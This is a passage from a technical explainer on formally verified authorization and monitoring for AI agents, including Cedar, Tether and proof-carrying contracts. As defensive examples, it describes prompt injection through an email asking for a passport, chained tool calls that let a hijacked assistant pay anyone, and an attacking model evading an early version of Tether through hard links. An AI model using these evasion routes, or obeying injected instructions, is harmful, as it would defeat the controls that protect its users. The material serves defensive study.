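| Succinct cryptographic proof | Only if the proved statement includes it | Only if the proved statement includes it | Only if the proved statement includes it | Yes, for the public data | Yes, for the list whose hash the finance office signed |

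## Policy engines whose rules are proved in advance

If the bank's own policy engine decides the Acme payment, the call needs no certificate. Mathematics is still useful, because people can prove things about the engine and its rules before any call arrives. They might want to prove any of three statements:

- The engine is correct. For example, it never allows a call that one of its rules prohibits, whatever the rules are.
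- The rules have a certain property. For example, they never allow a payment above 500 euros.
- A particular call is allowed. For example, the bank may now pay Acme 480 euros.

With proof-carrying authorization, each call comes with a proof that it is allowed. A policy engine instead computes the decision itself, and the bank relies on earlier proofs and tests for confidence in the result. The bank needs assurance both that the rules are well written and that the engine applies them correctly, because an error in either can lead to a wrong decision.

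### Ana's rule in Cedar

In Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, each policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`. The engine allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. It therefore refuses anything that nobody has permitted, and one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. Ana's rule could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"AnaAssistant",
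    action == Action::"pay",
    resource == Account::"AnaCompany"
)
when {
    context.amount <= 500 &&
    context.spentThisMonth + context.amount <= 2000 &&
    context.approvedSuppliers.contains(context.recipient)
};
```

The assistant supplies the amount and recipient. The bank has to add the month's total and the list of approved suppliers from its own records, because Cedar retains no data from earlier requests. With the total at 1,300 euros, the engine allows the 480-euro payment to Acme. It refuses a payment of 900 euros because no permit policy matches.

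Suppose the finance office can also freeze a supplier during a dispute:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.frozenSuppliers.contains(context.recipient) };
```

This blocks a payment to a frozen supplier even if Ana's rule permits it. But if a policy causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores that policy. If the bank's software failed to send the list of frozen suppliers, Cedar would ignore the prohibition and the payment would go through. To prevent this, Cedar's validator checks policies in advance against a schema, which describes the data that requests contain. Policies that pass cannot cause type errors like this one, provided the requests match the schema.

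### A model in Lean and an engine in Rust

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar* how they checked the engine. They first wrote a short, readable version of it in Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs, to serve as Cedar's specification. They proved that this version always refuses a request when a forbid policy matches or no permit policy does, that the order of the policies makes no difference, and that evaluation always finishes.

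Customers run a separate version written in Rust, which nobody had proved correct. It uses Rust because few developers know Lean, Lean lacks many useful libraries, and debugging it could mean reading compiler-generated C code. The Lean version was faster in tests, taking a median of 6 microseconds per decision compared with 10 for the Rust version.

The team used differential random testing to connect the two versions. Every day, a program generated millions of random policies, requests and sets of data, ran them through both versions and checked for differences in the results. These tests, together with random tests of parts that had no Lean model, uncovered 21 bugs. In one case, the Rust version accepted IP addresses containing octal numbers, which the Lean version rejected.

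Work on the proofs exposed four more bugs, all in the validator. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs that random testing was very unlikely to produce. The tests also missed an error in how the Rust engine handled `in`, the operator that checks whether someone belongs to a group.

A bank that uses Cedar therefore trusts a well-tested engine with proofs about its design. It also trusts more code than a proof checker would need. Cedar's Rust evaluator and authorizer took 4,877 lines and its parser 4,114, compared with 1,540 for Appel and Felten's checker.

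### Searching for a forbidden call

To find out whether the rules themselves have a property, one can use an SMT solver. This is a program that takes a logical formula about things such as numbers and text, and looks for values that make it true. The trick is to ask for a counterexample. If Ana wants to know whether her rule could ever allow a payment of zero or less, she asks the solver for values that satisfy the rule and also break her requirement:

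```
amount <= 500
and spent_this_month + amount <= 2000
and approved(recipient)
and amount <= 0
```

The solver might return an amount of −5, a monthly total of 0 and Acme as the recipient. Ana's rule has had this gap from the start. Depending on the bank's software, a negative payment might do nothing, or it might lower the month's total and make room for more spending. Once Ana adds the condition `amount > 0`, a counterexample would need an amount that is both above zero and not above zero. The solver then reports that none exists, which proves that the rule never allows a payment of zero or less. It uses the laws of arithmetic and logic to rule out whole ranges of amounts at once instead of testing each one.

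NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox that restricts the files and network destinations an agent can reach, has a policy prover that works this way. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduced the approach in September as a way to reason about permission changes in long-running agents. The prover translates the sandbox's policy into constraints for the Z3 solver. It then searches for concrete values that satisfy both the policy and a dangerous property, such as a program being able to read a private file and send data to an outside address.

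Problems like this often come from settings that each look reasonable on their own. A guide to the tool, *Policy Prover*, gives the example of a read-only file system with a writable folder mounted inside it. Another is a list of permitted destinations that a wildcard in the port numbers makes far too broad.

The same method can compare two versions of a policy. The solver looks for a request that the new version allows and the old one refuses. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives the example of a shop that offers bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that it didn't get before, even though adding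 a condition looks like tightening the policy. Cedar's analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

The Cedar team designed the language for this kind of analysis. Its translation into formulas is sound, complete and decidable, so the solver misses no counterexamples, reports no false ones and can in principle always reach an answer. Raman's *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026) gives decidable comparison as one reason for OpenShell's move to Cedar. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a similar Z3-based tool for another language, CEL. Google is concerned that AI agents now write policies themselves and may produce one that passes every existing test but fails on other inputs.

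### AWS's gateway for agents

AWS announced Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, part of its platform for running agents, in December 2025. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no Cedar policy permits. An administrator can write the policies directly or describe them in ordinary language, in which case the system works like this:

1. A language model translates the description into Cedar.
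2. A program builds a schema from the tools' own descriptions, and Cedar's validator checks that the draft refers to tools and arguments that exist.
3. A solver looks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions.
4. Any errors go back to guide corrections to the draft.

For example, a draft rule might permit refunds only for customers whose tier is both gold and platinum. No customer can have two tiers, so the rule can never allow a refund, and its writer probably meant "or". The solver can detect this error without information about the administrator's intent, but it cannot detect that a limit of 5,000 euros should have been 500, because either limit makes a consistent rule.

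The gateway can also work out which tools the policy would always refuse and leave them off the list it sends the agent. However, an agent with a bank password and another route to the internet could bypass the gateway.

### Harmless calls in a dangerous order

Cedar's analysis and OpenShell's prover consider one action at a time, as Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, point out. Some dangers appear only when an agent makes several calls. Suppose Ana's assistant also maintains the supplier list, and the bank uses that list to decide who is approved:

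```
add_supplier("Mallory Ltd")     allowed: the assistant maintains the list
pay("Mallory Ltd", 480)         allowed: Mallory Ltd is now on the list
```

Each call obeys the rules, but together the two calls let a hijacked assistant pay anyone. A solver can find such a sequence if the formula describes how each call changes the system's state. One standard method uses a separate copy of the variables for each point in the sequence, so the supplier list has one copy before the first call, one between the calls and one after the second. The solver then searches for a series of allowed steps that ends in a payment to a supplier the finance office never approved.

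AWS Greenlight, which became available in preview on 1 December 2026, applies automated reasoning to sequences of agent actions. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. A language model drafts rules from material such as company procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight flags rules that conflict and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. A team can see which recorded calls a change would have blocked before accepting it. The approved rules then go to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. According to *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026), the sandbox checks what an agent has already done before letting it run another command.

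CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson as saying that Greenlight's solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools. The solver also looks for permissions that are harmless on their own but dangerous together, which is the problem with the supplier list.

Dickson praises AWS for documenting the assumptions behind these results, and some of those assumptions are very important. The analysis relies on what tools report, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a ban on paying "Acme" might not stop a payment to "ACME Ltd". Greenlight checks an agent's permissions only for the gateway that the customer names, so the agent may still be able to reach a different one. Some checks also end without an answer.

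### A 0.1 percent error rate

At the launch, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that even very reliable agents need such controls. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, quotes Garman as saying that a 0.1 percent error rate over 1,000 loops gives "about a 35% success rate". The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

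```
0.999^1000 = 0.368
```

That is 36.8 percent, so Garman's figure is slightly low. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task, but real agents sometimes correct their mistakes and sometimes repeat them.

A policy engine catches only the errors that break a rule. If half of the agent's errors do, and the agent recovers every time the engine refuses a call, the error rate falls to 0.05 percent and the success rate rises to about 61 percent. To reach a 95 percent success rate, the engine would have to catch about 95 percent of the errors. That seems unlikely for invoices, where many mistakes, such as paying 480 euros instead of 408, break no rule.

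### Proofs for any number of calls

A solver that searches sequences of up to ten calls cannot establish that the eleventh is safe. But some properties have a short proof by induction, which covers sequences of any length. Ana's monthly cap is one of them:

- At the start of the month, the total is 0, which is below 2,000.
- If the engine allows a payment, it has just checked that the old total plus the amount is at most 2,000, and this sum becomes the new total.
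- If the engine refuses a payment, the total stays the same.

The total can therefore never exceed 2,000 euros, however many payments the assistant attempts, as long as the bank checks and updates the total in a single step. This proof covers every payment in advance, so no payment needs to carry its own proof.

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in November 2026, uses proofs of this kind for coding agents. These agents are hard to control because they run shell commands, whose effects may be hidden inside a script. In the paper's main example, an agent runs the same command twice to upload the file report.txt. The first upload is harmless, but before the second, the agent copies a confidential inventory into the file. An engine that checks only the command can't distinguish the two uploads.

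Tether keeps a security label for every file, such as Public, Sensitive or Secret. When the agent copies the inventory, the report's label changes from Public to Sensitive, and the rules then block the upload. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable layer over the file system, records its requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

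The policy is a Lean program, so the same text is used for enforcement and for proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of a policy with 24 rules. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context (the material the model has read) if none is there at the start. The proof resembles the one for Ana's cap, because every action that could bring data into the context has a rule that refuses Secret data.

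They used a language model to write the proofs and Lean to check them. Proof-carrying code also separates proving from checking, but here both happen only once for each policy and property. Progent, another recent system for agents, also checks tool calls against written rules, but Sistla and colleagues classify it, like Cedar, as stateless, so it could not follow the inventory from one file to another.

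The experiments replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether's rival was Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a language model reviews each command:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tether | 100% of 344 | 4.7% of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

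These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action, so they exclude runs that used databases or background processes. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22 percent in the other require an understanding of content that no formal monitor has, for example to catch an agent adding malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit. They also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so its perfect score may not carry over to new attacks.

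The Lean proofs assume that Tether correctly identifies what each command did. When another language model tried to get around an early version, 40 percent of its attacks succeeded, partly because the tracing missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After three rounds of repairs, no attacks succeeded.

### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, one of the designers of the logic in Nexus, studied run-time monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program before it breaks a rule. His *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation always happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterward.

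"Never pay more than 500 euros" is a safety property, but "every approved invoice eventually gets paid" is not, because the assistant could still pay after any delay. A monitor that can only stop calls cannot make it pay. Nor can a monitor precisely enforce a rule such as "the assistant's payments reveal nothing about salaries", because that requires comparing what the assistant does with what it would have done if the salaries had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. Tether's labels are a cautious substitute that sometimes blocks harmless actions. For example, a command that searches every file on the disk counts as having read the secret ones.

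An enforceable rule can sometimes replace an unenforceable one. *Agentproof* (2026), a system for checking agent workflows, includes rules that after one event, a second must happen before the first can happen again. Ana could require the assistant to file each receipt before it makes another payment. The monitor can't force the assistant to file the receipt, but it can refuse the next payment. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that allows a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, could be the beginning of a permitted sequence. This stops an agent from departing from the procedure, but not from abandoning it halfway.

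Schneider's limit applies to monitors that rely only on what they have observed. Methods that examine a program before it runs, such as proof-carrying code, avoid this limit because they can analyze all the program's possible runs.

### Rules that no program can fully analyse

Checking rules in advance also has a limit. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) models a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and a list of permissions in each cell. Commands change the table. For example, a file's owner might give someone else permission to read it, or a program might create a file, which adds a column.

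Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that whether a given permission could ever appear in an access-matrix cell that lacked it is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every possible set of commands. Their proof shows how to design commands that imitate the steps of any computation, with the permission appearing if and only if the computation finishes. A program that could always predict whether the permission would appear could therefore predict whether any computation finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

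Much useful analysis is still possible despite this result. If commands can't create anything new, the table has only finitely many possible states, so a search must eventually end. Cedar's analysis is decidable because it covers only single requests under fixed rules. A tool that searches sequences of calls in a system as general as the 1976 model must limit its search or sometimes give no answer. Even when no program can handle every policy, someone may find a proof for a particular one, as with Tether's seven properties.

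### When the engine is enough

A policy engine is enough for Ana's payments, and attaching a proof to each one would add nothing, because the solver can check her rule for gaps in advance and the induction covers her monthly cap.

But if Ana's company runs the engine and the bank receives only the answer "allowed", the bank has to trust the company's software, rules and data, or obtain all three and repeat the decision. If several organisations' engines contribute to the decision, the bank can check a proof in a shared logic instead of running them all.

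A proof can also show that a program never sends payroll data outside the company. Tether instead runs the program in isolation to see what it does, but this works only for effects that Tether can observe and undo. It can hold back a payment request, but the bank's software runs outside the sandbox, so Tether can't show whether the request would lead to an extra fee or a second payment. To rule these out beforehand, someone has to reason from a model of the tool.

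## Proof-carrying contracts: proving what a call can do before it runs

In October 2026, Ciliberto and colleagues published Proof-Carrying Contracts, a framework that uses models of how tools behave to rule out harmful effects before a call runs. An agent sends a Lean proof with every tool call. The proof shows that certain conditions will stay true whatever happens during the call, if the tool behaves as its model describes. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct.

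### Conditions in place of permissions

Someone writing an ordinary policy sets rules about which calls may run, then has to work out whether those rules prevent the harm in question. Ciliberto and colleagues use an autonomous car to illustrate the difficulty. It is easy to say that the car must not crash, but hard to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering would lead to a crash.

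In a proof-carrying contract, people write down what must remain true and supply a model of each tool, but they don't list the permitted calls. The Airlock uses these to work out what the agent must prove about each call, and the agent looks for the proof.

Suppose an agent has 2,000 euros for three nights in hotels. A rule that caps each night at 600 euros keeps the agent within budget, but it also blocks a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which total only 1,900. If the agent has to prove only that the total stays within 2,000 euros, it can make all three bookings.

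### States, tools and models

The framework uses a few terms in a precise sense:

- A state records everything that matters to the contract at one instant, such as the money committed, the bookings made and the time.
- A tool consists of the inputs it accepts, a program that carries out the operation, and a tool model.
- The tool model, D, is a relation between an input and two states. D(i, s, s′) means that if a call with input i starts in state s, the state s′ may occur at some point during the call.
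- The view is the part of the state that the agent can see.
- The constraint, C, is the condition that every state must satisfy while the contract is active.
- A contract combines the possible states, a constraint, a view, the agent's tools, a control tool that only the Airlock can use, and a test of whether the contract is active.

A tool model has to cover failures, half-finished operations and changes that the tool does not cause, such as a price rise during the call. It must include every outcome that can happen, though it may also include some that never do. A model of a hotel booking for up to 900 euros might allow either no change or a recorded booking that raises the committed total by 900 euros. Broad models are easier to get right, but if a model allows too many outcomes, the agent can't prove that useful calls are safe.

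### What each call has to prove

The obligation for a call to tool T, with input i and view v, is this:

```
Obl_T(i, v)  means

∀ s.  if s is active and View(s) = v and C(s), then
          (∃ s'. D_T(i, s, s'))
      and (∀ s'. D_T(i, s, s') → C(s'))
```

In words, for every active state that satisfies the constraint and matches what the agent can see, the agent must prove that the model allows at least one outcome and that every allowed outcome satisfies the constraint.

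The agent has to consider many states because its view may be incomplete. If the travel agent couldn't see how much money it had already committed, the total could be any amount up to 2,000 euros. A total of exactly 2,000 would leave nothing for another booking, so the agent could never prove that a paid booking was safe.

Without the requirement of at least one outcome, a call with no possible outcomes would satisfy any constraint. Suppose a contract has a tool called `settle` that pays the agent's company once the work is complete. The contract's designers impose this condition by restricting the model so that `settle` has no possible outcomes while the work is unfinished. "Every outcome satisfies the constraint" is then true, because there are no outcomes to violate it. An agent could prove this immediately and collect the money without doing any work. Requiring at least one outcome makes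 the obligation false until the work is complete.

### The Airlock's loop

The agent runs in a sandbox whose only connection to the outside world is through the contract's tools. The Airlock's software is open, and the parties can use a hardware feature called remote attestation to confirm which version is running. They therefore don't have to trust whoever hosts it. The process goes like this:

1. The Airlock checks the evidence for the contract's assumptions and runs the control tool, which starts the contract only if everything is in place.
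2. It publishes a numbered view of the current state.
3. The agent sends a request that names the tool, the input, the view it relied on and how many control steps may pass before the call runs. It attaches a proof.
4. The Airlock forms the obligation itself and checks the proof against it. Meanwhile, the control tool keeps running.
5. If the proof is correct and has not expired, the Airlock makes the call once. If the proof is wrong, the agent gets an error message and can try again.
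6. The control tool runs again, and the Airlock publishes a new view.

The control tool is necessary because a contract can be violated while the agent is doing nothing. Suppose an agent runs computing jobs on a budget of 100 euros. The jobs cost up to 10 euros a minute and take up to three minutes to stop, so the Airlock must keep 30 euros in reserve. When the bill is 60 euros, the control tool can safely wait another minute, since 60 + 10 + 30 is 100. When the bill reaches 70, waiting another minute could bring the final bill to 110, so the control tool stops the jobs. It can also close the contract, for example when a deadline is near.

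### Proofs about a changing world

The state may change while the agent writes its proof and the Airlock checks it. Ciliberto and colleagues handle this with a delayed obligation. The agent chooses a number of control steps, n, and proves that the call would be safe in every state that those steps could lead to:

```
for every compliant active state s that matches the view,
and every active state u that the control model allows
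within n control steps of s,
    the call meets both requirements when it starts in u
```

Suppose a contract forbids paying more than 500 euros for a plane ticket. The view shows a price of 480 euros, which can rise by at most 1 euro per control step. With an allowance of 15 steps, the agent has to prove that the purchase is safe at any price up to 495 euros, ignoring any rise during the purchase itself. A longer allowance gives the agent more time but makes the obligation harder to prove. With 30 steps, the price could reach 510 euros, so the obligation is false and no proof exists.

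The allowance covers only control steps. If another of the agent's calls runs first, the Airlock rejects proofs based on earlier views. This prevents the problem with Ana's five payments, where every proof relied on the same outdated total.

### A trip on 2,000 euros

In the main worked example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may have been built to favour the agency. Three conditions must hold throughout:

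```
spent <= 2000
and nobody except the consulate has received the passport
and every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7
```

Here `spent` counts money committed, including fees, even if the hotel has not charged it yet. The goal is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300 euros in escrow. The money goes to the agency when its agent proves it has met the goal. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass without that proof, the family gets the money back.

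The agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. Belvedere has no rating, so a successful booking would break the third condition. The obligation is false, so the agent cannot find a valid proof. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the contract keeps the first answer.

The agent then gets a rating of 8 for Hotel Aurora and books the first night for up to 900 euros. The proof is a short Lean script that checks each possible response by calculation. If the booking fails, the total stays at 0. If it succeeds, the total is 900, which is below 2,000, and the rating of 8 is high enough.

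With 900 euros committed, the agent could prove some further bookings but not others:

| Request for night 2 | Total if it succeeds (euros) | Provable? |
|---|---:|---|
| Aurora, up to 500 euros | 1,400 | Yes |
| Aurora, up to 1,100 euros | 2,000 | Yes |
| Aurora, up to 1,101 euros | 2,001 | No, over budget |
| Belvedere, up to 260 euros | 1,160 | No, rated 5 |

The 1,100-euro booking would be a bad idea because it would leave nothing for the third night. The agent would then miss its goal and the agency would lose its fee. The family would get its escrow back, but it could still owe the hotel 2,000 euros. The conditions limit the family's spending but don't guarantee a usable trip.

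Next, the agent downloads its email. This call is easy to prove safe because receiving mail affects none of the three conditions. One message claims to come from the visa office and asks for the passport to be sent to x@visa.io. The agent believes it and tries to send the passport. The obligation for sending a document reduces to showing that the contract allows the recipient to have it, and x@visa.io isn't on the list. The Airlock therefore refuses the call without having to recognise the prompt injection. The agent also can't copy the passport's contents into another message, because the view hides them.

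Once all three nights are booked, the agent asks for its payment. The visa is still pending, so the goal is false and the Airlock refuses. The agent sends the passport to the consulate, which grants the visa. The proof is now another short calculation showing that each night has a booking and the visa's status is "granted". The Airlock pays the agency 300 euros without asking the family, so the family can't withhold the money.

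### Judgments that no formula gives

No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family. For questions like this, the parties appoint an expert when they sign the contract, and the expert's answer counts as true under the contract. In the travel contract, the expert is a particular language model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. A human reviewer could do the same job.

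This brings back some of the weaknesses that the proofs were meant to avoid. The expert reads material that the hotel may have written, and a hotel could write its description to win a high score. If hidden text in a review led the expert to give Belvedere an 8, the agent could produce a valid proof for the booking. Keeping the first answer stops the agent from asking again until it gets a better one, but only for the same hotel and evidence, so an agent that could choose the photos might submit different ones.

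Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties test the expert on difficult and hostile examples, specify what evidence it receives, limit repeated attempts, and agree on when new evidence justifies another look. They add that how well these measures work still needs to be evaluated.

### Could a policy engine do the same?

Every obligation in the travel contract comes down to comparing numbers or looking something up. A policy engine could enforce the same limits on bookings with a rule like this:

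```
spent + amount <= 2000 and rating(hotel) >= 7
```

Such an engine would accept the nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros, so the limit of 600 a night offers rather weak protection. The contract helps here because nobody has to work out a separate rule for each tool.

Ciliberto and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any rule that uses the same models and view and never allows a call that could break the constraint must refuse every call whose obligation is false. A safe engine can therefore allow at most the calls whose obligation is true, and it can allow all of them only if a program can always decide whether the obligation is true. If the obligation is undecidable, every safe engine must refuse some safe calls.

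The two methods can work together. If someone has proved that an engine's rule is safe, applying that proof to any call the engine allows proves that the call is safe. An organisation could let its engine handle routine calls this way and ask the agent for a new proof only when the engine refuses.

Proofs are more useful when a tool runs programs, as with the rule about payroll data. Ciliberto and colleagues' framework allows such rules, but its worked examples involve money, bookings and messages, and a policy engine could decide most of the obligations in them.

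### Two theorems and seven assumptions

Once a contract starts, the constraint holds at every instant until the contract closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. This is the commitment theorem, and its proof is an induction like the one for Ana's monthly cap. The control tool starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraint. After that, every control step and accepted call keeps the constraint true, so each operation begins in a state that satisfies it.

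The completion theorem covers contracts that follow a standard template, such as the travel contract. It says that a contract can end in only one of three ways:

- It never starts, because the necessary conditions are missing.
- The Airlock runs the agreed settlement, after the agent has proved the goal.
- The Airlock runs the agreed termination, for example because the visa was refused.

If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will finish its work or the bank will complete the transfer.

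Both theorems require the first four assumptions in the table. Extending their conclusions from the state to the real world also depends on fidelity and adequacy. Isolation makes the result apply to every agent, including a malicious one.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs. | The checker has a bug. |
| Coverage | Each tool model includes every state that can occur during a call. | The booking tool retries and commits 900 euros twice, but the model allows for only one commitment. |
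| Initialization and control | The control tool starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between calls. | The control tool waits too long and misses the deadline. |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its loop and runs exactly the call it checked. | Someone changes the amount after the check. |
| Fidelity | The state remains a correct description of the world. | The hotel charges more than the amount on record. |
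| Adequacy | If the state satisfies the constraint, the world has the protection that the parties specified. | The parties want to limit the cost of the whole trip, but `spent` leaves out flights. |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock. | The agent also has the password to the mailbox. |

The checker itself could have a bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean had a soundness bug.

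Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean version of their framework, with formal definitions and checked proofs matched to results in the paper. The paper describes this version only briefly and doesn't list which theorems it covers. Lean can confirm that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but not that a real hotel or payment company meets those assumptions.

### From the record to the real world

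Fidelity is the assumption that depends most on other companies. For payments, Ciliberto and colleagues propose a ledger in which the Airlock reserves money before it sends a payment instruction. Each instruction has a limit, and three amounts must stay in order:

```
amount charged <= limit issued by the provider <= amount reserved in the ledger
```

If the Airlock reserves 900 euros for Aurora and the hotel has charged 850 so far, the order is 850, 900, 900. The contract keeps total reservations within 2,000 euros, so total charges must also be within 2,000.

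If the ledger recorded money only when a receipt arrived, it would still show 0 after the first instruction for 900 euros. The agent could send two more such instructions, each with a valid proof, before any receipt came back, and the hotels could then charge 2,700 euros in total.

This design also deals with two problems that came up with Ana's bank. If the connection fails, the Airlock retries with the same identifier so that the provider treats both attempts as one payment. If the provider may add a fee, the ledger must reserve enough to cover it. Both solutions work only if the provider recognises repeated identifiers, respects the limits it issues and accepts instructions only from the Airlock.

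Bookings are harder because a signed message shows only that the booking service confirmed a room, and the hotel may cancel it later. The parties have to decide whether a booking in the state means "the service confirmed this room" or "the hotel is still holding this room". If they choose the second, somebody has to ensure that the hotel keeps holding the room.

Much of this work is reusable because a capability module packages a tool with its model and the proofs about it. The same payment ledger could serve many contracts with different budgets. Before combining two modules, someone has to check that neither interferes with the other. For example, a hotel might charge an earlier payment while the agent is making a new booking, and the payment module must allow for this.

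### Isolation and remaining risks

If the travel agent could also send email directly, it could send the passport to anyone while the Airlock was handling another call. Ciliberto and colleagues consider adding such actions to the tool models. But if the agent could break the constraint during any call, every call would have an unacceptable possible outcome, and the Airlock would have to refuse them all. They therefore recommend removing the agent's ways of acting outside the Airlock. Direct access is acceptable only if the agent couldn't use it to break the guarantees.

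The sandbox may still need a connection to the company that runs the language model. That company receives whatever the agent sends it, and proofs on tool calls don't prevent this. The parties must either accept the company as a recipient or run the model somewhere more private.

Ciliberto and colleagues also acknowledge that a contract may not express what its parties want, and that the parties may have to agree in advance who pays if an assumption fails. A contract can serve both parties and harm everyone else, for instance by helping companies keep to a harmful agreement. The theory so far covers one agent under one contract, with shared resources and subcontracts left for a second paper.

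### Can models find the proofs?

Ciliberto and colleagues report no experiments, so they don't measure how often agents find the proofs they need, how long this takes, how many tasks agents complete or what it all costs. They say a good test should count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that refuses everything would have no violations. There seem to be no published replies or independent tests yet.

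The closest evidence comes from verification conditions, the formulas that a program must satisfy to be correct. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) collects 600 of them, half from real C programs such as parts of the Linux kernel. They average 583 basic terms each, far more than the obligation for a hotel booking. In January, the best model proved only 2.08 percent of them on its first attempt.

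By October, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) could settle 597 of the same 600. It uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without extra training and lets the model split a problem into parts, hand these to copies of itself and try many approaches at once. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the later system made many attempts and also counted disproving a statement as settling it. Even so, proofs for something like the travel contract should rarely be hard to find, and Lean's ordinary automation can handle most of the arithmetic without a language model.

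Ganguly and colleagues also made a harder test from Rust programs, where proofs had to handle details such as loops and numeric overflow. With 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7 percent). The generator wrote some statements that were meant to be false, so not every missing proof is a failure of the prover. The result is still probably a better guide to obligations about programs, where proofs have the clearest advantage over policy engines.

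Proofs for tool calls don't need the maintenance that proofs about software do. Langley (2026) recalls in *We have proof automation now* that the engineers who verified the seL4 operating-system kernel spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Part of the difficulty in such projects is keeping the proofs up to date as the code changes. A proof for a hotel booking is used only once, so nobody has to maintain it.

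The tool models and general proofs in a capability module need maintenance, and people may still have to do some of it. A presentation published by Lean (2026) describes a 39,000-line verification of part of the Move programming language. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

Time may be the bigger problem for difficult calls. If the control tool runs once a second, an agent that spends 30 minutes on a proof needs an allowance of at least 1,800 control steps. Its proof must cover everything that could change in that half hour. No such proof would exist for a ticket whose price can rise by 1 euro per step.

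## Explanations for people and proofs for machines

When the Airlock rejects a proof, the agent gets an error message and tries again, but people need more than an error message. If the bank refuses the Acme payment, Ana wants to know why and what she can do about it. If a payment goes through and turns out to be a mistake, an auditor wants to know who was responsible.

Suppose the bank refuses to pay Acme 480 euros because the finance office hasn't approved Acme as a supplier. People use the word "justification" for four different things, which look like this in the refused payment:

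- A proof would have to derive `approved(Acme)`, and nothing the assistant holds lets it do that.
- The determining rules are the rules that settled a policy engine's decision. No rule forbade this payment, but none permitted it either, so the engine has no rule to name.
- An explanation that a person can act on describes what would change the outcome. Ana could use the message "the bank will pay once the finance office approves Acme".
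- The agent's stated reasons are whatever the model writes about its own call, for instance that Acme is an old supplier and the invoice is urgent. They might be true, but the bank can't rely on them.

### What policy engines return

Cedar's engine returns its decision, a list of the policies that determined it, and any errors. If it allows a call, the list contains the permit policies that matched. If the finance office had frozen Acme, the list would contain the policy about frozen suppliers. But when the engine refuses a call because no policy matched, the list is empty. Ana's rule failed on only one of its conditions, and the response doesn't identify which one.

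Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the same difficulty with its main access-control system. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* distinguishes an explicit denial, in which a policy forbids the action, from an implicit denial, in which no policy allows it. An implicit denial therefore has no forbidding policy to name. For explicit denials, AWS's messages gave only the type of policy until January 2026, when they began to name the exact policy, though only within the same account or organisation (AWS, 2026).

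Vague refusals can make a system less secure. Xu et al. (2017) studied how administrators deal with denied access and found that many security errors came from trial and error. They consider the lack of adequate feedback a fundamental cause. An administrator at Ana's company who couldn't tell that only the approval was missing might delete the approval condition from the rule. The Acme payment would then go through, but so would unapproved payments to anyone else.

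### Computing the missing credential

A policy engine normally reasons from facts to a decision. Abduction works backward from a desired decision to the facts that would produce it. *The Role of Abduction in Declarative Authorization Policies* (Becker and Nanz, 2007) showed how to add abduction to an engine for Datalog, the restricted rule language behind Binder and SecPAL.

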